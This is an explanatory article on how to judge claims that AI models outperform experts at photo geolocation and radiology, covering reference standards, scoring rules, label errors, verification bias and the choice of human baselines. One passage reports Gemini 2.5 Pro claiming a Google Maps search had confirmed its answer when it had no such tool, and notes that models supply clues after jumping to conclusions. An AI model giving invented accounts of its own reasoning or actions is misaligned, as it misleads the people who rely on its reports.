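# How to Tell When AI Models Surpass Expert Humans: Evidence from Photo Geolocation and Radiology

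## What it means to surpass experts, and how the tasks are scored

Photo geolocation is the task of working out where on Earth someone took a photograph, using only what the picture shows. Doctors make a similar kind of inference when they decide from an X-ray or a mammogram whether a patient has a disease. People take years to become good at either task. In both fields, researchers have reported AI models that match or beat trained people. How much such a report means depends on who those people were, what conditions they worked under and how the researchers scored the answers.

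In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion of the geography game GeoGuessr, works out where a typical photograph was taken. A house with white walls and a red hip roof suggests Spain or Portugal. The trees look like eucalyptus, which points to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts are flat and wide, a style common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly picks Galicia. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, can attempt the same task. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models 500 street scenes and asked them to locate each one and give reasons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed one country road in Germany, mainly because of a white roadside post with an orange reflector, but the road was in Czechia.

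*Artificial intelligence-based model for predicting pulmonary arterial hypertension on chest x-ray images* describes a program that uses a chest X-ray to estimate the probability, between 0 and 1, that a patient has high blood pressure in the arteries running from the heart to the lungs. The paper compares the program with nine doctors: seven lung specialists with more than eight years of experience and two radiologists with more than fourteen. If the program and a doctor disagree, a cardiologist can find out which is right by passing a catheter into the heart and measuring the pressure.

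### Why these two tasks suit the question

The catheter and the location that Google's Street View cameras record with each image both serve as reference standards. A reference standard is an independent source of the right answer, so using it doesn't require trusting the expert or the model.

Many tests of AI have no independent source of correct answers. Researchers often ask people to label examples and then treat the labels as the truth. Suppose an expert labels 100 pictures and gets 90 right. A flawless model would score 90 against those labels, while a model that copied the expert's ten mistakes would score 100. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes the general point that treating human labels as the truth assumes that humans are better than any model trained on them. Chess avoids this problem because the rules determine who won, and geolocation avoids it because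 the photos' coordinates are recorded. Radiology comes close to avoiding it because scans can be checked against biopsies and later diagnoses, although a biopsy can miss a tumour and a diagnosis can arrive late.

Both fields also have ways to identify expert humans. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) reports that GeoGuessr had about 65 million players by 2023. The game's highest competitive tier, the Champion Division, holds the top 0.01% of them. Radiologists have no such ranking, but they have qualifications and years of practice, and researchers can measure their accuracy in reader studies, experiments in which several people interpret the same set of scans.

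### Five claims in one word

A person who calls a model "superhuman" at one of these tasks could be making any of five claims:

- It is more accurate than the average expert.
- It is more accurate than the best expert.
- It is more accurate than a panel of experts who pool their answers.
- It is more accurate than experts who have their usual tools and time.
- It can do something that no human can do at all.

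People easily confuse these senses. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traces how this happened in language research. IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess, and IBM's Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so both machines faced the best people available. Researchers used the same vocabulary for tests of language understanding, but no longer compared machines with the best people. In SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the human baseline (the measured performance of a stated group of people) was an average of individual scores on one task and a majority vote of five people on several others. A vote removes many individual mistakes, so these baselines are not equally hard to beat. Most of the people were crowdworkers with a little training, so a model that beat them had not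 beaten an expert in any of the five senses.

The best expert is hard to identify. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose to place a model on the distribution of human scores, giving the model and the people the same tasks, instructions and tools. They consider requiring the model to match the top human score, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A top score can be the result of luck, and the strongest person in a sample may be much weaker than the strongest in the world.

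A panel can do better than its individual members because their mistakes partly cancel, but it does not always do better than the best one. In *Magnetic resonance imaging in diagnosis of indeterminate breast (BIRADS 3 & 4A)*, four radiologists rated the same scans separately and then by consensus. One of the four ranked every cancer above every healthy scan, and the consensus fell just short of that. The set contained only three cancers, so this example is weak evidence about panels in general. Larger groups may be far harder to surpass. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system more capable than large organisations of people.

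Tools and time can decide a comparison before it starts. The nine doctors in the chest X-ray study had at most five seconds per image. In a clinic they could look for longer and call up the patient's history and earlier scans, so a program that beats them at five seconds has beaten doctors in a hurry. Sometimes the conditions differ in both directions at once. When Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, set models against recorded guesses from GeoGuessr championship finals, the finalists had had one minute and an interactive map, while the models had up to 40 steps of looking around and no map. (The best model scored below the better finalist.)

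*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) defines doing what no human can do as separate from exceeding people at tasks they can already do. Tasks that no human can do have no human baseline to beat. If a model extracts something from an X-ray that radiologists cannot see, the claim depends entirely on the reference standard.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is one attempt to formalise these distinctions. It rates a model "Competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms all humans. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the model with adults who are fluent in English. The scale covers comparisons with the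 average expert and the best one, but it has no level for panels of experts and doesn't specify whether the humans may use tools. Its "Superhuman" level also combines abilities that no human has with better performance at tasks humans can do.

The percentiles also depend on who counts as "skilled". If all 65 million GeoGuessr players count, the top 1% is 650,000 people, and a model could be labelled "Exceptional" while losing to all of the roughly 6,500 players in the Champion Division. The 99th percentile of practising radiologists, by contrast, would be a very demanding standard.

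### Scoring a guess on the map

GeoGuessr shows a player a Street View panorama, and the player marks a spot on a map. The closer the mark, the more points, up to 5,000. The company does not publish the rule, so Haas and colleagues recorded results from the game and worked backwards. For the world map they arrived at approximately

score = 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location. Mao and colleagues give a more general version from player analyses, 5000 × exp(−10d / D), in which D is the length of the map's diagonal. For the world map D is 14,916.862 km, and a tenth of that agrees with the constant in the first formula to within 0.1%. A map of a single country has a smaller D, so the same miss costs more points there.

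On the world map, the score halves with about every 1,035 km of error. A guess 1 km away earns about 4,997 points, 10 km about 4,967, 100 km about 4,676 and 1,000 km about 2,559. Cutting an error from 100 km to 1 km takes much more skill but adds only about 321 points, while a guess 2,500 km away loses more than 4,000. The average score therefore mostly measures how often a player avoids the wrong part of the world, and it hardly separates good guesses from excellent ones.

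Results from PIGEON, the specialist model that Haas and colleagues built for Street View images, show this effect. PIGEON has a component that refines a guess after the model has chosen a region. When the team removed it from one version, the share of guesses within 1 km of the target fell from 4.84% to 1.32% on 5,000 test locations, while the average score fell from 4,531 to 4,522.

For this reason researchers usually report other measures as well. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) lists the common ones: the mean error, the median error, and the share of guesses within 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km. A few guesses on the wrong continent dominate the mean, while the median reflects the typical case. The five distances correspond roughly to street, city, region, country and continent.

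These measures can rank the same two players differently. Suppose player A always misses by 100 km, while player B misses by 1 km nine times out of ten and by 2,500 km the tenth time. A has the better average score (4,676 to 4,591) and mean error (100 km to 251 km). B has the better median error (1 km to 100 km) and places 90% of guesses within 25 km, while A places none. Whether a model "outperforms" experts at geolocation can therefore depend on which measure is used.

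### Scoring a scan

A reader, which in this field means a person or a model that interprets a scan, usually gives each scan a rating for how suspicious it looks. Somebody then has to choose a cut-off at which suspicion becomes a positive call. Here are eight invented scans, four from patients with a disease and four from healthy people, with one model's ratings out of 100:

| Scan | Disease present | Rating | Cut-off at 50 | Cut-off at 25 |
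|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 90 | flagged | flagged |
| B | yes | 70 | flagged | flagged |
| C | no | 60 | flagged | flagged |
| D | yes | 55 | flagged | flagged |
| E | no | 40 | not flagged | flagged |
| F | yes | 30 | not flagged | flagged |
| G | no | 20 | not flagged | not flagged |
| H | no | 10 | not flagged | not flagged |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader leaves unflagged. With the cut-off at 50, the model flags three of the four diseased scans and leaves three of the four healthy ones unflagged, so both figures are 75%. Lowering the cut-off to 25 also flags F, the remaining diseased scan, and E, a healthy one, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity drops to 50%. This moves the model to another operating point (a cut-off and the sensitivity and specificity that come with it)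 without making the model better or worse.

Human readers have operating points too. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists rated lesions from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more meant recalling the patient. The developers of the chest X-ray program chose their cut-off by the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one and so gives the two rates equal weight. In the invented set, cut-offs of 25, 50 and 65 all score 0.5 on the index. The choice among them would matter a great deal to a screening clinic, because one misses half of the disease cases and another flags half of the healthy people.

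The AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* explains the area under it as the chance that a reader rates a diseased case as more suspicious than a healthy one. The eight scans form sixteen pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan. A and B each rank above all four healthy scans, D ranks above three and F above two, so the model orders thirteen pairs correctly. The AUC is therefore 13/16, or about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

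Because the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, it can hide practical failures. If every rating in the table were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.81, but a clinic with its cut-off at 50 would flag nobody. The AUC can also hide cases where a radiologist outperforms the model. A radiologist who flags only A, B and D has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 100%. The model can match that sensitivity only by flagging C as well, so the radiologist is better at that sensitivity.

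### Checking answers and checking reasons

Every score so far is based on the answer, either how far the guess was from the recorded coordinates or whether the diagnosis matched the patient's actual condition. Graders can also check the reasons by asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They usually do this with a reasoning chain, the written list of observations and inferences that a person or model gives to support an answer.

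A model can pass one check and fail the other. In an example from Talreja and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a photograph of a bus stop in Ukraine and wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the location. A test that counted only correct countries would have given it full marks, even though it had no search tool and could not have run that search.

Checking reasons also takes more than one kind of knowledge. Anyone can confirm that the white post is in the photograph of the Czech road. Deciding whether such a post points only to Germany takes knowledge of the region or a reference book. It is harder still to tell whether the post led the model to its answer, since Talreja and colleagues found that models tend to jump to a conclusion and then supply clues to justify it.

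When an answer is checked matters as much as what is checked. A GeoGuessr player learns the true location moments after the round ends, and only points are at stake. A radiologist may wait days for a biopsy result, or years for a disease to become apparent, and the patient needs a decision before then. The overseer is the person or system responsible for accepting or rejecting a model's answer. When the decision is due, the overseer has the image, the answer, any reasons the model gave and the model's record on earlier cases. That record comes from checks made after those cases were decided, and it helps only to the extent that the new patient resembles the earlier ones.

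In medicine, the decision also affects whether anyone later learns if it was correct. If the model flags a scan, the patient may have a biopsy, which would reveal a false alarm. Patients whose scans it clears usually don't have a biopsy, so a missed cancer counts as a correct answer until it causes symptoms or appears on a later scan.

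## Establishing the right answer

Comparing a model with a group of experts requires an answer key that neither side wrote. In radiology, researchers often cannot get one for every patient, so they use a substitute. With some substitutes, a model that is better than the experts will look worse.

### Reference standards from strongest to weakest

The sources that depend least on anyone's reading of the picture come first.

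1. Recorded coordinates. Nobody's judgement of the scene enters a Street View location. Photographs that people upload themselves are less reliable, because the location tag may be missing or wrong. Coordinates also don't show whether the picture contains enough evidence for anyone to find the place.
2. Tissue diagnosis. A pathologist examines a sample from the suspicious area, as with the tissue-confirmed cases in PANORAMA, a study of pancreatic cancer on CT scans. The sample is evidence from outside the scan, so it can show that every radiologist was wrong. But the needle can miss the tumour, a sampling error that *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* lists among the causes of false negatives. Doctors also take tissue only from patients they already suspect.
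3. Later diagnosis or follow-up. Researchers look up what happened to the patient in the months or years after the scan. This covers people who never had a biopsy, but somebody has to decide how long to wait, and some patients drop out of the records.
4. Expert consensus. Several experts read the same scan and vote, or talk until they agree. That removes many individual slips but not the mistakes they all make. If a tumour leaves no sign that any of them can recognise, the consensus is that the patient is healthy.
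5. Labels extracted from routine reports. Software searches the reports that radiologists wrote during ordinary care for the names of diseases. The labels then contain the radiologists' mistakes and the software's as well. Reports also leave things out: HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now?* notes that a report may cover all the lines and tubes of an intensive-care patient with the word "stable".

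Studies often use tissue samples to confirm cancer and follow-up to confirm its absence. When researchers have only another imperfect test for comparison, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends that they report "positive and negative agreement" instead of using the terms sensitivity and specificity, which could mislead. If a radiology paper relies on a consensus but reports sensitivity and specificity, its readers have to interpret those figures as positive and negative agreement.

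### When experts write the answer key

Suppose a disease is either present or absent, and an expert labels a set of scans and gets 90% right. A model that is right 95% of the time takes the same test, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the expert's. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases. A second expert who is as good as the first matches in 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

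| Who takes the test | Truly correct | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Second expert, unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| Model, unrelated mistakes | 95% | 86% |
| Flawless model | 100% | 90% |
| Second expert who shares half of the labeller's mistakes | 90% | 90% |
| Model that copies all of the labeller's mistakes | 90% | 100% |

If the readers' mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, the better reader still scores higher. But the lead shrinks from five points to four, and someone who treats the labels as the truth will think the model errs on 14% of scans when it errs on 5%. The ranking becomes unreliable when one reader shares the labeller's mistakes and the other doesn't. An expert who trained in the same department as the labeller could tie with a flawless model. Similarly, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* describes a simulation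 in which two tests were compared against an imperfect reference standard. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were badly off only when one test's errors were correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

Machine learning produces this situation routinely, because developers often train a model on labels from the same source as the test labels. A very high score can then be a bad sign. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished, puts the accuracy of its own test labels at 97.1% and warns that a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. (The estimate rests on 197 clips and one listener.)

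People who label data can also copy the model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people assigned topic labels to quotations, some working alone and some with suggestions from a language model. The researchers scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. On one topic, GPT-4 scored 0.28 against labels from people working alone and 0.82 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

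If several people label every case, there is a partial way out. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* derives two limits that need no true answers at all:

- The average annotator's true accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between annotators, where the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves.
- The model's true accuracy is at least its agreement with the annotators' pooled label.

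If five annotators are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, any two of them agree on 82% of cases, which caps their average accuracy at 92.5%. Their majority vote is right about 99.1% of the time, so the model that is right 95% of the time agrees with it in 94.2% of cases. This agreement rate is a floor on the model's accuracy. Because it is above the annotators' cap, the model is better than the average annotator, provided the test is large enough to rule out luck. With a single labeller, the floor would have been 86%, too low to show that the model is better.

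The second limit holds only if, when the pooled label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the wrong one. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes fails this condition, and researchers can't easily check it without the true answers. The method also gives no information about the best annotator.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and for years an annual competition used it to rank image-recognition models. Its builders searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked people whether each picture showed that class. Each picture got one label even if it showed several things.

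The human baseline for ImageNet, a 5.1% error rate, comes from an experiment in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The competition allowed five guesses per image. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more at about a minute each and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, that year's winning model, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, in nearly half of those cases because the right class had not come to mind. If the second annotator's error rate had become the baseline, models would have passed it in 2013, when the best entry got 11.2% wrong.

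A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a model that missed 4.94%, which the team believed was the first published result to surpass humans on this task. On 1,500 images, the difference between 4.94% and the annotator's 5.1% is about two pictures, and chance alone could move the annotator's figure by a percentage point either way. The team warned that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

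Five years later, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to repeat the human test with more people and a better answer key. The researchers collected every distinct guess that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images and marked each one right or wrong. Roughly 18% of the original ImageNet pictures had more than one right answer. Five people then trained for the task, wrote a guide to the confusing classes and labelled 2,000 images. On the original pictures they scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%. The five were 3% to 9% better than models had been in early 2015. Some of the same researchers had earlier gathered new pictures by closely following ImageNet's procedure. On these, the people's scores changed by less than a percentage point, while the models' scores fell by five to eight points.

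By this key, the 2015 claim came about five years too early. But the study has its own weakness, because all five labellers were also its authors. Three of them had written the first version of the key, and all five revised it after the test. As precautions, those three did not look at the images for six months, and nobody could see which answers were their own during the revision. The two labellers who had never seen the images before still scored slightly higher than the best model.

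That year's other relabelling study, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), shows the copying effect in real models. It asked crowdworkers which of up to eight candidate labels applied to each image. The best recent models predicted these new labels better than the original ImageNet labels did, so the models had become more accurate than the answer key used to grade them. But part of their progress on the old key came from learning which of several right answers the labelling process tended to produce. For example, a picture of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and ImageNet has a class for each. In the desktop computer class, a model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time.

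In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. The errors had lowered some models' scores more than others. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared scores under the original and new labels on 625 classes. A model trained on ImageNet's own labels scored 90% under both, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, rose from 76% to 82%.

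Keeping only the images that models get wrong, to make a saturated test harder, can fill it with mislabeled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that of the images that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels all missed, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of the whole set. The 2020 crowdworkers and the 2026 annotators agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Careful people with plenty of time still disagree about what some of these photographs show, and there is no test like a biopsy to settle it.

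### CheXNet

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) announced a model that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays labelled by software that searched the radiologists' reports. For the test, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 X-rays without any information about the patients.

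Those 420 X-rays had no independent diagnoses, so the team scored the readers against one another. It compared CheXNet with each of the four radiologists and averaged the four F1 scores, then compared each radiologist with the other three and CheXNet. The radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442. CheXNet scored 0.435, which was above their average of 0.387 but slightly below the best of them. The team put the difference from the average at 0.051, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084.

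These scores measure agreement, so if CheXNet had correctly found a pneumonia that all four radiologists overlooked, both it and the radiologists would have lost points. Scores around 0.4 mainly show how little the radiologists agreed with each other. A model trained on the reports of many radiologists may also come to resemble a typical one, which would raise its agreement with any given radiologist without making it better at finding pneumonia. The experiment can't show whether CheXNet scored higher for this reason or because it was more skilled.

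Critics concentrated on the labels in ChestX-ray14. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), by the Australian researcher Luke Oakden-Rayner, checked the labels against the images. Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think* reported that some of the problems he found were significant. The 420-image test did not have these particular errors because radiologists had labelled those images afresh. But the CheXNet team also claimed the best published results on all 14 conditions in the dataset, and for that claim it both trained and tested its model on the report labels. If the software consistently mislabelled some kind of image, a model scored higher by learning to make the same mistake.

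Oakden-Rayner also asked whether "pneumonia" in these labels meant the appearance on the X-ray or the illness. Rajpurkar and colleagues themselves point out that doctors may call a hazy patch pneumonia if the patient has had a fever and a cough, and use a vaguer word otherwise. Neither the radiologists nor the model had the patient's history, so some of their disagreements could not be settled from the image.

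### Patients whose condition nobody checked

Tissue diagnosis would have avoided most of these problems, but doctors mainly biopsy patients whose scans someone flagged, which creates a distortion called verification bias.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people have cancer. A radiologist flags 40 of them and 60 healthy people, and all 100 have a biopsy. A model flags the same 100 people plus five of the ten cancers that the radiologist missed. The model is better, with a sensitivity of 90% against 80% and no extra false alarms. Researchers who test only on the patients with biopsies will miss this difference, because the five extra cancers are not in their data. Researchers who count everyone without a biopsy as healthy will wrongly conclude that the model is worse, because they will measure the radiologist's sensitivity as 100% and count the five extra cancers as false alarms.

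The bias can also favour the model. Every healthy person in the biopsy group is there because the radiologist wrongly flagged them. The radiologist's specificity on that group is therefore zero, and a model that clears even one of these healthy people looks better by comparison.

A real case of the first kind appears in *Contrast-enhanced ultrasound versus CT angiography for endoleak detection after EVAR*, a review of two ways to find leaks around a graft in the aorta. In 116 paired examinations, the ultrasound showed a leak and the reference, based mainly on CT, did not. In 67, the reference showed a leak and the ultrasound did not. By convention the 116 count as false positives, but some may be slow or delayed leaks that CT missed.

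Follow-up partly fixes this problem. If researchers track the unbiopsied patients to see who later falls ill, they may find the ten missed cancers. The length of follow-up has to suit the disease. After one year, a slow tumour may still cause no symptoms, while after ten years, a tumour that started long after the scan will count as a miss. The controls for REDMOD, a model that looks for early signs of pancreatic cancer, have three years of follow-up. Researchers also need to follow the people nobody flagged as carefully as those somebody did, or the missed cancers will still be recorded as healthy cases.

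### Rechecking only the disagreements

When a model disagrees with the answer key, it is natural to ask an expert to look again. Kisel and colleagues did this with images where GPT-4o contradicted their new labels. In about half of the single-label cases, the annotators replaced their label with GPT-4o's answer or added it. To save effort, Beyer and colleagues similarly kept the original label without a second look when all their models agreed with it, which happened for about half of the 50,000 images.

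Reviewing only the cases where the model and the labels disagree is an efficient way to find errors, but it favours the model in a comparison with experts. Suppose the labels on 1,000 scans are 90% correct and so is the model, and half of the model's 100 mistakes are ones that the labeller also made. The model and the labels then disagree on 100 scans, and a flawless referee corrects the labels on those. Nobody reviews the 50 scans where the model and the labeller made the same mistake, so the model's answers there still count as correct and it scores 95%. A new expert who is also 90% accurate, but whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, scores 86% against the corrected labels. The expert falls nine points behind an equally accurate model mainly because the expert gets most of those 50 scans right and is marked wrong.

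Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for judging tests without a perfect reference, says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Researchers can still investigate the disagreements if they don't change the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of extra laboratory tests on discordant samples but keeps the original performance figures. Researchers could also recheck a random sample of the agreements to estimate how many shared mistakes remain.

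Another option is to estimate the answer key's error rate and recompute the results. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* does this for a stroke-detection program whose reference standard was a consensus of radiologists, trying a range of assumed error rates for the consensus. The correction assumes that the consensus was no more likely to be wrong on cases the program got wrong than on other cases. This is the most doubtful assumption for a program trained on radiologists' labels.

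### Questions to ask about a reference standard

- Where did the right answers come from, and did that source have evidence that the readers under test did not?
- Did any of the experts in the comparison, or the model, help to write the key?
- Did the developers train the model on labels from the same source as the test labels?
- Who decided which patients got the definitive test?
- How do the researchers know that the healthy patients were healthy, and how long did they wait to find out?
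- How often is the key wrong, and is the model's lead bigger than that?
- If somebody corrected the key, did they also recheck cases where the model agreed with it?

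## Choosing the humans to compare with

Even with a sound answer key, the choice of human baseline can decide whether a model appears to have surpassed experts.

### Who takes the test

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 difficult scans to four board-certified radiologists, four radiology trainees and five general-purpose models. The certified radiologists averaged 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The same laboratory, CRASH Lab, later reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%. It outscored the trainees, who are doctors working in radiology, but was still 32 points behind the certified radiologists.

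Certification is only a rough guide to a doctor's skill. It shows that the doctor met a standard for the whole specialty, perhaps years ago, but it doesn't measure how well they read the kind of scan used in the test. GeoGuessr ranks are more direct evidence because players earn them by doing the task itself.

Some researchers want a much broader comparison group than experts. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, grade each question by the share of the world's population, p, that would answer it correctly. The difficulty level is −log_B(p). With B = 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. These baselines suit claims about general ability but work badly for radiology. Most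 people have no training in it, so reading an ordinary mammogram would count as extremely hard.

The number of people matters because experts differ. *PhthisisBioMed Artificial Medical Intelligence*, a paper on chest X-ray software, argues that one physician's opinion is not an appropriate benchmark for this reason. Suppose radiologists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The average of four randomly chosen radiologists has a standard error of 4 points, no matter how many scans they read. With 25 radiologists, it falls to 1.6 points.

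### Time, tools and case history

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions alone can change a human score. They took 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 scored above 66.9%, but only six scored above 81.0%.

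Time limits had a similar effect in CAMELYON16, a 2016 competition to detect the spread of breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports an AUC of 0.810 for pathologists with a time limit and 0.966 without one. The five leading algorithms averaged 0.960, which is far above the result with a time limit and about equal to the result without one. Twelve pathologists took part, and *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* reports that 11 had a time limit, so the 0.966 appears to come from one person.

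Doctors also normally know something about the patient. *Multimodal AI diagnostic system for neuromyelitis optica based on ultrawide-field fundus photography* compared a model with six ophthalmologists on 200 photographs of the back of the eye. The disease in question is an autoimmune condition that attacks the optic nerve. From the photographs alone, the senior specialists were right 78.3% of the time and the residents 33.3%. With clinical information these figures rose to 98% and 70.2%. The model scored 90.2% and 97.8% in the two tests, so its clear lead over the specialists disappeared once they had the information they would have in a clinic. (The paper calls the model's figures precision and the doctors' figures accuracy, so the two may not be strictly comparable.)

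Letting human experts use reference material can change whether they or the model score higher. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared nine physicians with GPT-4V, an early general-purpose model that could read images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each physician answered questions in their own specialty. Working from memory, the physicians got 77.8% right, while GPT-4V got 81.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the physicians could use the internet and other resources, they got 95.2%. But the journal publishes the answers online, so some of that gain may have come from looking them up.

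Incentives and preparation can raise the human score too. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, paid its human experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant, so its human baseline measures people working with AI.

The right conditions for a comparison depend on the claim. If the claim is that a model gets more information from an image than a radiologist does, both should have only the image. The radiologist should also have the patient's history, earlier scans and normal reading time if the claim is that a hospital could rely on the model instead.

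### Why a panel is harder to beat

Suppose five experts each get 80% of cases right and their mistakes are unrelated. Every case has two possible answers, and the panel gives the answer that at least three of them choose.

| Members who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.8⁵ | 32.77% |
| Four | 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 | 40.96% |
| Three | 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² | 20.48% |
| At least three | | 94.21% |

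A model that is right 90% of the time beats every member by ten points and loses to the panel by four.

Shared mistakes shrink the panel's advantage. Suppose that on 30% of cases the five experts always give the same answer, perhaps because they learned the same rule, and that this answer is right 80% of the time. On the other cases, their mistakes are still unrelated. The panel's accuracy falls to 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 94.2% = 89.9%, very slightly below the model's. If the experts gave the same answer on every case, the panel would be no more accurate than a single expert.

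Adding experts to a panel doesn't help with cases that none of them can read. Suppose that one scan in ten shows a disease but no sign of it that any expert recognises, and that each expert gets eight of every nine remaining scans right. Each expert is then right 80% of the time overall. A panel of five reaches only 89%, and even a panel of hundreds could not exceed 90%.

Kang and colleagues found that, even under the best viewing conditions, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that the majority of people got wrong. Many of these questions depended on small details in large pictures that people may not have been able to see on a fixed-size screen. Letting people zoom in might have helped, but asking more people to vote would not have.

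Some researchers pool human answers more generously, counting a problem as solved if anyone solves it. In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students 23 problems from its FrontierMath benchmark. The teams had four and a half hours and internet access, and the winners received cash prizes. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the problems and the average team 19%, but the teams together solved 35%. The average probably understates expert ability, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, while the 35% probably overstates it, because it gives the humans eight attempts at each problem and the model one.

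In radiology, counting a case as solved if anyone gets it right would be even more misleading. Five independent experts who are each 80% accurate would together score 99.97%, but a doctor who received conflicting opinions from them would not know which to believe.

### Why the best score overstates the best expert

Suppose that 20 radiologists each read 100 scans, and all have a true accuracy of 80%. Chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 4 points, so the highest score will usually be about 87%. A researcher who reports this as the best radiologist's accuracy is overstating it, because that person's expected score on another 100 scans is still 80%.

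Experts differ in skill, so some of a top scorer's lead is usually real. If the radiologists' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 4 points, the top score would be around 90%, and the radiologist who got it would average around 85% on a second test. Researchers can therefore use one set of scans to choose the best person and a fresh set to measure that person's accuracy. The best of several models also needs to be measured on fresh data. In CAMELYON16, for example, the winner's AUC of 0.994 was the highest among 32 algorithms.

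Choosing the best person separately for each task makes the baseline even harder to beat. In *TasteVal*, at least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Even if the experts were equally skilled, that baseline would be higher than any one of them could expect to score across all the tasks. *AppSci-Bench* reports a similar comparison alongside the individual scores. Its AI agent trailed the better of two human attempts on most tasks, although neither the agent nor the humans were consistently ahead.

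### What published baselines leave out

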